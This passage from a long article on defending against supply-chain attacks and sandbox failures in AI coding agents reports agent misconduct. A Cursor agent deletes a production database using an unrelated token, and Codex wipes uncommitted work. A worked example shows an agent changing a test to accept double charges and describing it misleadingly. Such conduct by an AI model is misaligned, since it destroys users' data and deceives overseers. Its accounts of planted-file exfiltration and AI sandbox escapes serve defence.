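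npm silently skips unapproved scripts, so the first sign of trouble may be a failed test several steps later. The change also affects packages with no visible install script, because npm used to compile some of them automatically.

An approval can also cover more than the developer intended. Kochan's example in *pnpm 11.0* approves the package electron by name, without a version. If an attacker later took over electron, the old approval would let the new release's script run.

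Turning off install scripts would have stopped the axios attack but not the attacks on node-ipc and litellm, so the later steps need a sandbox even if no install script runs.

### The logic of waiting

Most of the well-known malicious releases disappeared within hours, so a project could have avoided them with a short cooldown, which automatically delays upgrades.

A project that waits a fixed period after a release is published before installing it will install a malicious release only if that release is still available when the period ends. The wait also delays every security fix by the same period.

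Update bots check for releases on a schedule, so whether a bot proposes a malicious release depends partly on chance. If a bot checks every I hours and waits until a release is c hours old, its chance of proposing a malicious release that is available for T hours is (T − c) / I, limited to between 0 and 1. This assumes the release is equally likely to appear at any point between checks. The malicious axios release was available for 2.9 hours, so a bot that checked once a day had about a 12 percent chance of proposing it with no waiting period and zero chance with a one-day wait.

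The next table applies the rule to six attacks. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gives the time for chalk and debug, two JavaScript packages that attackers took over in September 2025. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* gives the time for Nx. The last row is the 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems use, and its time comes from insanitybit's *On dependency cooldowns* (2025).

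| Attack | T | Wait of 3 hours | Wait of 1 day | Wait of 3 days | Wait of 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework, first version | 31 min | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| chalk and debug | About 2 h | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| litellm | 2 h 32 min | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| axios | 2 h 54 min | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Nx | 4 to 5 h | Installed | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
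| xz | About 5 weeks | Installed | Installed | Installed | Installed |

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends waiting at least three hours, according to Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems adds dependency cooldowns to counter supply chain attacks*. That wait would have avoided the axios attack by six minutes. Waiting a day adds a comfortable margin, but extending the wait to three weeks would have given no further protection against these six attacks.

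Other samples support longer waits more strongly. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. Woodruff calculated that a 14-day wait would have prevented all but one.

These samples all omit undiscovered attacks, which by definition have the longest T. They also overrepresent popular packages, and a one-day wait is probably much less effective for an obscure package like bits than for axios.

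T is also longer for anyone who downloads from a company mirror that still holds a copy of the release.

### Would waiting still work if everyone did it?

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait depend on others to install first and suffer the consequences. He argues that if everyone waited three days, nobody would be left to discover the attack.

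The objection is strongest for attacks that people discover by using the software. Someone found the xz backdoor because a system was running slower than expected. If every user had started using that version three days later, the discovery might also have come three days later, and the wait would have gained nothing. In the rule, T would have risen along with c.

Automated scanners and security researchers examine new releases without running them in a real project, so their part of T doesn't grow when users wait. Outsiders spotted the axios attack within about 40 minutes, and that speed probably didn't depend on how quickly ordinary projects upgraded. Even if everyone adopts cooldowns, they should therefore keep working against malware that scanners can recognize.

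insanitybit makes a different objection, that the past attacks took place when attackers expected their victims to upgrade quickly. If most projects waited, attackers could write malware that stays inactive for longer, and nobody knows how well cooldowns would work then. GitHub concedes that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own maintainer, or a compromised build system.

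Both objections are about how well a cooldown will protect projects in the future. They give little reason to install releases in their first hour today, when attackers still mostly rely on speed.

### What projects choose

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot between July 2025 and April 2026. Only 135 of them, about 9 percent, had set a cooldown. Three of these removed it temporarily while they investigated why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests, but none abandoned it.

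Of the projects that set a general delay, 64.3 percent chose seven days. Their tools may have influenced this choice more than their own judgment did. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security reasons, 43 followed a warning from a linter, a program that checks code or settings for common mistakes. By default, one linter, zizmor, flags any Dependabot cooldown shorter than seven days.

Tanaka and colleagues didn't measure whether cooldowns prevented any attacks, and they stress that their results don't identify the best delay. Their study ended before July 2026, when GitHub gave Dependabot a three-day cooldown by default. Because of that change, a much larger share of projects now have a cooldown they didn't choose.

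### Current defaults

The table shows how the main tools handle install scripts and waiting periods. Nesbitt is the source for Renovate and the three Python tools.

| Tool | Install scripts | Waiting period | Exceptions and details |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Off until the developer approves them | Optional | Warns when the wait holds back a security fix |
| pnpm 11 and 12 | Off until the developer approves them | 1 day | Can make exceptions automatically |
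| pip, uv and Poetry | Wheels have none, but source packages can run build code | Optional | uv can set a different limit for one package |
| Dependabot | Not applicable | 3 days | Security updates don't wait |
| Renovate | Not applicable | Optional, but 3 days for npm packages in its "best practices" settings | Marks an update as pending until the wait is over |

pnpm's one-day wait is weaker than it appears. Kochan writes that pnpm won't select a release less than a day old. But according to *npm pnpm 11.1.3*, a copy of that version's release notes, the default mode has an exception. If version resolution still ends up with a release that is too new, pnpm adds it to the project's list of exemptions and installs it. This could happen when an agent asks for an exact version that came out an hour ago. A stricter setting prevents it, and a reviewer can also watch for new entries in the exemption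 list. Kochan says that pnpm 12 keeps the settings of version 11.

A waiting period set in an update bot doesn't apply to packages installed from the command line. Nesbitt points out that Dependabot can delay a Go project's updates, but `go get` on a laptop will still fetch a release that is ten minutes old. Coding agents mostly install packages by running commands, so a team that uses them needs to set the waiting period in the package manager or package proxy.

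The age of a release can also be ambiguous. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot measures age from the date of the underlying commit, so an action released yesterday from 100-day-old code passes a seven-day cooldown immediately.

### The newest release or an older one

Sharma and colleagues' YUL corrects stale versions as agents write them and requires the newest release, which is nearly the opposite of a cooldown. Sharma and colleagues criticize cooldowns for keeping projects on stale versions longer, but don't discuss the possibility that the newest release is malicious.

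Suppose webclient 3.1.2 came out an hour ago and 3.1.1 came out last month. YUL blocks the agent from writing 3.1.1 as an exact version, and a strict one-day cooldown blocks it from installing 3.1.2, so the agent can't satisfy both rules until tomorrow.

A version range avoids the conflict. YUL accepts ^3.0.0 because the range includes the newest release, and the package manager then installs 3.1.1 because 3.1.2 is too new. For exact versions, YUL's rule would have to change slightly to require the newest release that is at least c old. The agent would still have to look up versions instead of recalling them from training data, which is YUL's main benefit.

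For most projects, the extra delay is small compared with how far behind they already are. Sharma and colleagues cite an industry report in which the median dependency of production services was 278 days behind its latest major version. A three-day wait adds about one percent to that. The same wait is a much larger setback for a team that normally installs security fixes within hours.

### Letting security fixes through

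The usual compromise is to make ordinary upgrades wait and let security fixes through immediately. Dependabot does this by default. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, skips the wait for a package if the project's current version has a published security warning.

The exemption works only if the warning is genuine. insanitybit describes how an attacker who controls a package could publish a malicious release and then report a flaw in the previous version. Tools that exempt security fixes would then set c to zero for the malicious release, and any project that upgraded before its removal would get the malicious code. Conversely, a security fix that nobody has labeled as one is delayed like any other release.

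A narrow exemption from the waiting period limits the damage a malicious release can do. When a developer runs `pnpm audit --fix`, pnpm exempts only the lowest version that fixes each flaw. If the fix is in webclient 3.1.2, pnpm can install that version immediately, but a malicious 3.1.3 published the same afternoon still has to wait. An exemption for the whole package would let both through.

People can also decide exemptions case by case. One newsroom says its staff exempt an urgent release only after reviewing it (pnpm, 2025). Cargo, Rust's package manager, is testing a similar design. The developer requests an exact version and the lockfile records the choice, so nobody has to remember to remove an exemption later.

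An urgent fix can skip the cooldown, which takes days, and still go through the sandboxes, since the seven steps may take minutes or an hour. Those steps matter more when few people have examined the release.

### What a provenance record can add

A release's age doesn't show where it came from, so step 2 should also check its provenance. The simplest policy is to refuse any package without a signed record, but this would block many legitimate packages.

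pnpm has a more practical rule, which developers must turn on. As pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes it, pnpm then refuses a release if the evidence about its publication is weaker than for earlier releases of the same package. A package that never had provenance still installs. This rule should have blocked the malicious axios release without any waiting. Legitimate projects sometimes change how they publish, and a developer can then exempt a particular version.

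The rule wouldn't have blocked the malicious TanStack releases, because their provenance was valid. A provenance record shows which process built a package, but not whether an attacker controlled that process (Anderson, 2026).

Support also varies. Robert says PyPI has led the way since 2023 with trusted publishing, in which a build service proves its identity to the registry instead of storing a long-lived publishing token. But this works only with a few large build services, so the security of many packages now depends on those companies. PyPI also freezes a release after fourteen days, presumably to stop anyone adding a malicious file to an old version that people trust.

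Cooldowns and provenance checks protect against different weaknesses. The malicious TanStack releases passed the provenance check but were detected after about 20 minutes, so a one-day wait would probably have avoided them.

### Comparing the behavior of two versions

In step 6, the harness checks whether the upgrade changes what the software does. It runs the same build and tests with webclient 2.3.0 and with 3.1.2, each in a fresh sandbox from the same image. It records which files each run opens, which processes it starts and which connections it attempts, then keeps only the differences between the two recordings.

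Some differences don't matter, such as the random names of temporary files. The harness can find many of these by running the old version twice, because any difference between those two runs can't be due to the upgrade.

A comparison for webclient might produce these results.

| New event | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Writes temporary files during tests | Compress needs somewhere to work | Accept after a quick look |
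| Starts a compiler during the build | Bits has a compiled component | Accept if the package's documentation agrees |
| Tries to contact an unfamiliar server | Usage statistics, a missing component or theft | Hold the upgrade until someone finds out |
| Opens a fake SSH key | No legitimate reason | Reject the upgrade |

The fake key is useful because no part of webclient should open it, so any access is easy to interpret, whereas access to an unfamiliar file elsewhere might be harmless. The sandbox has no network, so the connection fails, but the attempt still appears in the recording.

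The type of sandbox determines where the recorder can run. In gVisor, the Sentry can record system calls outside the reach of the program that made them. With a microVM, the host can't see file names, so the recorder has to run inside it, where malicious code that takes over the guest kernel could falsify the results.

Permission systems for single packages make a coarser version of this comparison, and their published results give some idea of what to expect. In Ferreira and colleagues' study of npm, 27 of 5,042 updates needed a new type of permission. At that rate, a project with 200 upgrades a month would have about one such change to investigate. That is manageable, but nearly all of these alarms would be false. If one update in 10,000 were malicious, even a check that caught every attack would raise more than 50 false alarms for each real one.

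A comparison of individual files and addresses would raise more alarms than that, since a package can open a new file without needing a new type of permission. It should also catch more, and might have caught the node-ipc update that NodeShield missed, if the new version opened different files or contacted a different server.

Neither method detects code that doesn't run, including malware that waits for days or for a particular target. A clean comparison is therefore only weak evidence that an upgrade is safe. If the upgrade tries to read a fake key, that is strong evidence that it is unsafe.

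### Keeping the limits after release

Once the upgrade passes, webclient 3 will run in production for months, with real customers' data and working keys. The tests lasted only minutes and used no real customer data or working keys. If a malicious release goes undetected through the cooldown, it may do its first visible harm in production.

insanitybit points to attacks that would have reached this stage, because the malicious code ran when a program used the package. One was in num2words, a Python package that turns numbers into words. The package has no need for the network, but most services can contact any server. insanitybit would block most of the internet for such services and keep access to secrets separate from access to the network.

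A team can use the recording from step 6 to write those rules. If the old version of the service contacted only its database and a payment company, the production rules can allow those two destinations and block all others. The same rules should apply to webclient 3 until the team approves a new destination.

Runtime limits also help with packages that contain no malicious code. Suppose someone discovers next year that compress 4.2.0 has a flaw that lets outsiders run their own code through it. No check during the upgrade could have found a malicious change, because there wasn't one. Until the team installs the fix, the service's network rules may stop an attacker from sending the customer database to their own server.

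## Harm that a working sandbox does not stop

A sandbox that works perfectly stops the code inside it from reading files, changing folders or contacting servers in ways its policy forbids. This containment holds even for code nobody has read, because something outside the code enforces the policy on every run. But containment doesn't prove that the code is safe. The code may still do harm with access the policy allows, or do nothing harmful until someone runs it elsewhere.

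### Results that run outside the sandbox

Most of what a coding agent makes is supposed to leave the sandbox and end up in production. The sandbox's limits stay behind.

Files changed in the sandbox can run outside it sooner than the developer expects. OpenAI acknowledges that code in Codex's sandbox could alter a package installed in the project folder, and that the developer's editor might later run that package outside the sandbox, for example to format a file on each save. Git often ignores installed packages, so a reviewer may not see the alteration in the list of changes.

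OpenAI relies on the model's training to guard against some of the harm the sandbox allows. Training may prevent mistakes and make the model less likely to follow some planted instructions, but it doesn't stop the install script in bits, which can alter the same folder without involving the model.

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, cites seven escapes from coding agents' sandboxes. In most of them, the sandbox never failed, but the attack put a file in the project folder that a program outside the sandbox later ran.

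One remedy is to protect files that other programs run automatically. NVIDIA would stop agents from changing configuration files even with the user's approval, partly because a harmful hook saved in a shared project can affect everyone who copies it. A dependency upgrade needs an exception, though, because the agent has to edit the manifest, which can also contain commands that npm runs.

Commey's system, ZTAC, asks a person before an agent writes a file that another tool is likely to run. Of 74 test attacks of several kinds, 66 succeeded against a list of permitted tools, and 56 still succeeded after adding the kind of command sandbox that current agents use. ZTAC let 2 succeed and held 14 for a person to decide. Both successful attacks hid a secret in requests to a server the policy allowed.

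Commey found and fixed flaws in ZTAC while writing these attacks, so new attacks might do better. Whether the 14 held attacks are stopped also depends on the reviewer, and Commey doesn't count it as a failure of ZTAC if a persuasive description leads someone to approve a harmful request. ZTAC completed only 4 of 7 ordinary workflows. Programs running under it can't start other programs, so an install script that needs a compiler would presumably fail.

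Another remedy is to rebuild the program in a separate sandbox. The team takes only the source code and the lockfile out of the agent's sandbox and deletes everything else. The new sandbox then downloads the packages again and builds the program. This removes any changes that code in the first sandbox made to installed packages or compiled files, but it doesn't remove a harmful line in the source code or a package that was already malicious in the registry.

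### Lost work in the project folder

An agent that can edit a project can also destroy it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists users' complaints of such damage. One user reported that Codex wiped out six hours of uncommitted work by running a Git reset, although the project's instructions prohibited Git commands. Another said that Codex had discarded unrelated changes to make a pull request look clean. These individual complaints don't show how often this happens. A read-only .git folder might have blocked those commands, but any program with write access to the project's files can overwrite them without Git.

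Committing all work before the agent starts is an easy precaution, because the committed version is then in the .git folder, which Codex's default policy protects. Committing won't help with files that Git ignores, such as a local database of test data.

Working on a copy of a project protects the original files only until the developer brings the results back. Ark, a research agent described in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), copies the whole project to a temporary folder and never changes the original. It also shows the user each proposed set of changes before applying it to the copy. If the agent deletes a file that looks unused but that production needs, bringing its changes back into the project will delete the original file as well.

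### An upgrade that follows every rule

Suppose the company's service uses webclient to charge customers' cards. Webclient 2 gives up if a server takes too long to answer, while webclient 3 sends the request again. A developer asks an agent to install version 3 and make the tests pass. The agent can change the project folder and download packages through the proxy, but it has no credentials and no other network access.

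| What the agent does | Why the policy allows it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the manifest and installs webclient 3 | The manifest is in the project, and the packages come through the proxy | The service now repeats slow requests |
| Runs the tests | They need only the project's files | One test imitates a slow payment company and fails, because it expects one charge and counts two |
| Changes the expected number from 1 to 2 | The test is in the project folder | The test now accepts a double charge |
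| Runs the tests again | They need only the project's files | Every test passes |
| Writes "updated tests for webclient 3" in the pull request | The agent may describe its work | The description is true, but hides the problem |

After the release, the service may charge customers twice whenever the payment company responds slowly. If the service takes 20,000 payments a day and one in 1,000 gets a slow response, it could charge 20 customers twice each day, unless the payment company recognizes the repeated requests. Network limits in production wouldn't prevent this, because the second charge goes to the same permitted server as the first.

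NVIDIA says its guidance doesn't address inaccurate or manipulated output, and treats those risks as the user's responsibility. That is a reasonable limit for advice on sandboxing, because restricting code's access to files and network addresses doesn't ensure that it charges a customer the correct number of times.

A narrower permission would have helped. In a sandbox like those Willison describes, the team could make the tests read-only during an upgrade. The agent would then have to report the failure or change the service's code. But some upgrades require changes to the tests, for instance when a function is renamed. An agent can also write code that passes a test without solving the underlying problem. A reviewer who understood the payment test would probably question the change from 1 to 2, though the change is easy to miss among a hundred harmless edits.

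Stricter sandboxes don't fix wrong answers either. The spreadsheet program shown earlier ran in an interpreter that let it call only one outside function, and it added up the orders marked "no" in the paid column. If someone had typed "No" in 30 of 200 unpaid orders worth $50 each, its total would have been $8,500 instead of $10,000. The company could check the program against a few sheets with known totals, but only a sheet with inconsistent capitalization would have revealed this error.

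### A valid request to delete a database

A mistake the sandbox permits can do much more damage when the agent has access to outside services. An agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, and ran into a problem with credentials.

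Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* gives the account of Jer Crane, founder of the company that lost the data. The agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete a storage volume on Railway, the cloud platform that hosted the database, in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though an explanation that a model writes afterward is weak evidence of why it acted.

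Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token was valid, so Railway carried out the request as it would have for a person or a deployment script. Techzine reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover several months of data. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since restored all of it, and Financial Express reports that Crane confirmed the recovery.

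A sandbox that hid unrelated files would have kept this token from the agent. But if the agent's task had been to add a domain, it would have needed access to Railway, and even secret injection would have added the same token to its deletion request.

Railway also offers tokens for a single project, which a customer can limit to one environment. A token limited to staging couldn't have deleted production data. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Even a narrow token leaves its own environment exposed, and some tasks need access to production.

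Railway has also changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours, as they already did on its website. That gives the customer time to notice and cancel. A delay like this doesn't help once an agent has emailed every customer or sent data to someone else. Abdelwahab also goes too far in claiming that an agent can't go rogue with Railway's own MCP server, on the grounds that it offers only a fixed set of tools. An agent can still call a permitted tool on the wrong project.

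### What clean test runs can show

Repeated tests before a release can catch some harmful behavior, but catching rare behavior takes many runs. If a package misbehaves at random with probability p on each run, then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.01, a team that does 50 runs has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, chance of seeing nothing wrong.

If each run has a 1 percent chance of showing the behavior, it takes 299 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

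| Share of runs with harmful behavior | Chance that 50 runs all look clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 29,956 |

If code misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, a team needs about 3/p runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen. After n clean runs, the team can be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 3/n. After 50 clean runs, for example, the code could still misbehave in nearly 6 percent of runs.

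Sandboxes make these tests practical. If a test takes two minutes, 299 runs take about ten hours in one sandbox or ten minutes in 60 at once. But code can easily run more times in production than in any test. In a service that handles a million requests a day, a one-in-10,000 fault would occur about 100 times on the first day.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Sandboxes restored from one snapshot may share a random-number seed and much other state, so if the misbehavior depends on those values, the team may learn little more from 299 copies than from one. The formula also assumes that someone notices the misbehavior whenever it occurs. If the monitoring misses half the cases, the effective p drops from 0.01 to 0.005, and the team needs 598 runs instead of 299.

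### Triggers that exist only in production

Some malware activates only under a condition that no test meets. One version of node-ipc, for example, checked where it was running. On a machine that doesn't meet the condition, every run will look clean, whether the team does 50 runs or 50,000.

A team can make a test more like production by using the same folder names, setting the sandbox's clock several days ahead and adding fake keys. This also makes it more useful to compare the old and new versions' behavior, because the new version has more chances to act differently. But malicious code could still wait for a real customer's name or an instruction from the attacker's server. Cutting off the network makes the test safer but also blocks that instruction, so the recording may show a failed connection but not what the code would have done next.

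After the tests, the team can run webclient 3 on one production server out of 100 and wait before upgrading the rest. If the servers share the work evenly, a double charge or a crash would affect about 1 percent of customers at first. Upgrading one server first gives much less protection against theft. If all the servers use the same database password, malware on one of them can steal it and use it to access the entire database.

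The upgraded server therefore needs its own credentials and network limits. Those limits must remain in place after the trial, because malware can stay dormant for longer than any team would run one.

### Flaws that nobody planted

An accidental flaw can get past every test too. Suppose the flaw in compress 4.2.0 lets outsiders run their own code only if they send the service a specially made file. The project's tests all pass because they use normal files.

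More runs with normal files wouldn't help, because the formula for clean runs assumes that misbehavior occurs at random. An attacker who knows about the flaw can send the one file that triggers it, so the flaw could work every time in an attack even if it never appeared in the tests.

Fuzzing is a better way to look for such flaws because it doesn't rely on normal files. It works best when a fault causes a crash or another visible error. It is less likely to detect a missing login check like the one in LiteLLM, because the program runs without error even though the user isn't authorized.

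When someone publishes a flaw in the compress package, a team that has kept the lockfile for every release can quickly find the services that contain it. But attackers may have known about the flaw before it was published, and the team still needs time to test and release the fix.

Limits in production reduce what an attacker can do in the meantime, but they have to allow the service's normal work. The service has to read the customer database and send answers to customers. An attacker with an ordinary customer account might be able to make it include other customers' records in its replies, without contacting any forbidden server.

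The company can limit the harm further by running compress in a new sandbox for each uploaded file, with no access to the database or the network. An attacker who exploits the flaw then controls a sandbox that contains only the file they sent. The service still has to treat the unpacked result as untrusted, because the attacker may have chosen everything in it.

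## Sandboxes that fail or are not used

A sandbox can also fail to enforce its policy, and many developers run their agents without one. In either case, the install script in the bits package may get access that nobody meant to give it.

### Four kinds of boundary failure

| What fails | Example | Main defense | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The configuration | A container has more privileges than its task needs | Tested defaults | Someone adds an exception later |
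| The shared kernel | Code in a container exploits a flaw in the host's kernel | A separate kernel for each sandbox | The virtual-machine software has a flaw |
| The virtual-machine software | Code that controls the guest kernel exploits a flaw in the monitor | Fast patching | Nobody has reported the flaw yet |
| The placement of controls | A program inside the sandbox enforces the network rules | Enforcement outside the sandbox | The outside program makes a mistake |

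A sandbox can be configured unsafely even if its software has no flaws. A developer might give a container extra privileges to get one build working, then forget to remove them. A team can reduce this risk by using one tested set of defaults and checking each new sandbox before the agent starts. The check could try to read a fake key outside the project and contact a server that isn't on the allowlist, and the harness would stop if either attempt succeeded. It would still miss mistakes it wasn't written to detect.

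A sandbox with its own kernel protects against flaws in the host's kernel. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products at their default settings on one Linux server. The only product that used ordinary containers shared the host's kernel, so any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger would have applied inside that sandbox until someone patched the host.

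Controls inside a sandbox fail if hostile code gains full control there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them work from outside the guest kernel, so they would keep working if the agent controlled everything inside. The other four are enforced inside the guest, and Anthropic keeps them minimal because the outer layers provide the remaining protection.

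A control also has to take effect before untrusted code can run. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a hook in a downloaded project could run before the user agreed. Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. It fixed them by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before reading a project's settings.

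### Fixes that arrive late

Patching can be difficult because a sandbox product usually contains an isolation engine that someone else develops, such as Firecracker. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that when the person who discovered a flaw had coordinated with the engine's developers, they typically released a fix on the day the flaw became public. But a product's users got the fix only when the product switched to the new engine version. That took from no time to more than 471 days, and outsiders couldn't determine the delay for one hosted service. One microVM product still installed by default an engine version it had adopted over a year earlier, although newer builds existed.

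A sandbox's type is therefore a poor guide to how well it is maintained. Products of the same type also differed in design. One microVM product limited its host-side software to 55 system calls, while another had no such filter. Hostile code that took over this software could use many more of the host kernel's system calls in the second product.

A short list of published flaws doesn't show that an engine is secure, either. One of the engines had none, but it also had no fuzzing program, and no academic study had examined it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat its record as missing evidence and leave it out of that ranking.

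The study assumes a single organization running untrusted code on its own machines. It excludes attacks between customers who share a server, and the researchers didn't try to exploit unpublished flaws. A company that runs sandboxes for many customers would need further evidence.

### Stronger models

Help Net Security's *Breaking out* describes a March 2026 evaluation by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The models tested could escape badly configured containers but did not solve the hardest cases. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, this ability is likely to improve.

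AI companies have released stronger models since then. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4. Those tasks measure general hacking skill, so the scores don't show how much better GPT-5.5 would be at escaping a sandbox.

The conference abstract of *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, a newer summary of the March evaluation, gives no results for later models. A July review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), only repeats the evaluation's finding in general terms.

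The March results are best read as a minimum for what current models can do. They also involved only known weaknesses, whereas *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July exploited a previously unknown one.

### Poor construction or a limit of sandboxing

Coder's chief executive argues in TechRadar that the July escape reveals little about sandboxing in general. He says people often build sandboxes without the access controls and separated privileges that are normal on company networks, and that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. His company sells development environments, so it benefits if customers blame the escape on a badly built sandbox.

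The security company CrowdStrike takes a similar position in *Secure Agent Harness Execution*. It says that it uses seven independent layers of control and that none of its own attacking agents has escaped. This is also a company's account of its own product.

Anthropic's evidence is better because the company reports its own failures. Across its products, the failures were in the parts Anthropic had written around established components such as gVisor and the virtual-machine software, not in those components themselves. In the most serious incident, a proxy for Claude Cowork allowed traffic to Anthropic's own server without checking which account it was for. A planted file caused Claude to upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that server, even though the virtual machine worked as intended.

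Users depend on the whole product, including its proxy. If an attacker has taken their files, it doesn't help them that the virtual machine was not breached. The flaw in Docker Sandboxes was similar, because the microVM worked but the proxy could send a key to the wrong server. A fair test has to cover the sandbox as people install it, with its default settings, its network rules and the engine version it contains.

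Both views can be right because they are about different questions. The failures so far give little reason to abandon microVMs or user-space kernels, and Anthropic's experience is a good reason to use established components instead of writing new ones. But someone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended overnight needs to know how often complete, ordinary installations fail, including through configuration mistakes.

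### A scale with seven layers

The 0-to-4 scale that Coder's chief executive recommends comes from the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a system for comparing sandboxes published in March 2026. Its scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, rates how strongly a product enforces its limits in each of seven areas, which it calls layers. Network access illustrates the five levels:

- **0:** Programs can connect to anything.
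- **1:** A setting tells programs to use a filtering proxy, but they can ignore it.
- **2:** All traffic has to pass through the proxy, although an operator can change its rules.
- **3:** The kernel blocks forbidden connections, and nobody can loosen the rules during the session.
- **4:** The sandbox has no network connection at all.

The guide also scores how precise each control is, from 0 to 3. Turning the whole network on or off gets a 1, and rules that inspect the contents of each request get a 3. A control can therefore be strong but imprecise. For example, a sandbox with no network gets the highest score for strength but can't download webclient 3.

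*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, gives these strength scores for E2B, which runs sandboxes in Firecracker microVMs, and for Claude Code. A dash means the product doesn't address the layer.

| Layer | What it covers | E2B | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the code from the host | 4 | 3 |
| 2. Resource limits | Processor time, memory and disk space | 4 | – |
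| 3. File access | What the code can read, change or delete | 4 | 3 |
| 4. Network access | What the code can contact | 2 | 3 |
| 5. Credentials | Whether the code can see keys | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Permitted actions | What the code may do with its access | – | 2 |
| 7. Records | What people can find out afterward | 1 | 2 |

E2B has the stronger barrier between code and host, but it gets a 1 for credentials because the agent can read any keys the user supplies as environment variables. The guide counts data theft as addressed only if file access, network access and credentials all score at least 2, and both products miss that threshold because of their credentials score. According to georgebuilds, the most common setup combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable keys, which gives "a false sense of security".

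The guide rates a combination of two products by taking the higher score in each layer. This helps a team find gaps, but it assumes both products cover the same code. For example, a proxy that filters only the agent's web requests adds no protection against an install script that doesn't use it.

The scores need some caution because they describe a product as a user can configure it, and Claude Code's command sandbox is off by default. The guide also caps any control with an "escape hatch" at 1. Claude Code can ask to rerun a failed command outside its sandbox unless the team disables this option, so a strict reader might lower several of Claude Code's 3s to 1.

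A high score doesn't mean the software is up to date. A microVM gets a 4 for isolation even if its engine hasn't been patched for a year.

TechRadar points out that most of the published scores come from reading documentation. The taxonomy includes a program that tests a sandbox from the inside, which gives more trustworthy results. But the program can't detect monitoring on the host, and it misidentifies some virtual machines as unprotected processes.

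Coder's chief executive would add to the taxonomy a score for how well a product responds after containment fails, for example by replacing stolen keys, and a measure of how quickly an alarm reaches a person.

### Why layers do not multiply

If a sandbox has two layers of protection that fail independently, each against one attack in 100, both will fail against one attack in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100).

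Sandbox layers often share a weakness. Bubblewrap and a system-call filter are separate controls, but the same host kernel enforces both, so one kernel flaw might defeat them together. One mistake by an administrator could also turn off two otherwise unrelated controls.

Suppose a tenth of the first layer's failures come from a weakness that the second layer shares. In a million attacks, the first layer fails 10,000 times. In 1,000 of those cases, the shared weakness defeats the second layer too. In the other 9,000, the second layer fails independently one time in 100, which adds 90. Both layers therefore fail 1,090 times in a million, or about once in 900 attacks. That is nearly 11 times the rate obtained by multiplying the two layers' failure rates.

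Two layers both fail with probability p × (s + (1 − s) × q), where p is the probability that the first layer fails, s is the share of those failures that also defeat the second layer, and q is the probability that the second layer fails in the remaining cases. With p and q both at 1 in 100, the probability that both fail ranges from 1 in 10,000 when s is 0 to 1 in 100 when s is 1.

| Share of first-layer failures that also defeat the second | Both layers fail about once in |
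|---|---|
| None | 10,000 attacks |
| 1 percent | 5,000 attacks |
| 10 percent | 900 attacks |
| 50 percent | 200 attacks |
| All | 100 attacks |

Strengthening the second layer may therefore help less than reducing shared failures. If s is 10 percent and the team makes the second layer ten times as reliable, so that q is 1 in 1,000, both layers still fail together about once in 990 attacks. If the team instead halves the shared failures, both layers fail together about once in 1,700 attacks.

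The most useful second layer is one that can still work after the first fails. If code escapes a microVM and takes over the host, a network filter on that host may fail too, but a filter on a separate machine can still block connections. According to the scoring guide, a control that relies on the compute barrier can't be stronger than that barrier, but an outside credential proxy or log can be.

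Running more sandboxes doesn't add independent protection if they all use the same service. *Benchmark Contamination* reports that in the July incident, isolation first failed between the sandboxes, through an environment they shared.

The formula also depends heavily on the layers being "independent", as CrowdStrike calls them. Seven independent layers that each failed once in 100 attacks would all fail together once in 100 trillion. No company could test that figure, and one administrator account shared across the layers could make it meaningless. All these numbers, like the formula for clean test runs, also depend on failures happening by chance, which is no longer true once an attacker has found a route through both layers.

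### Developers who go without

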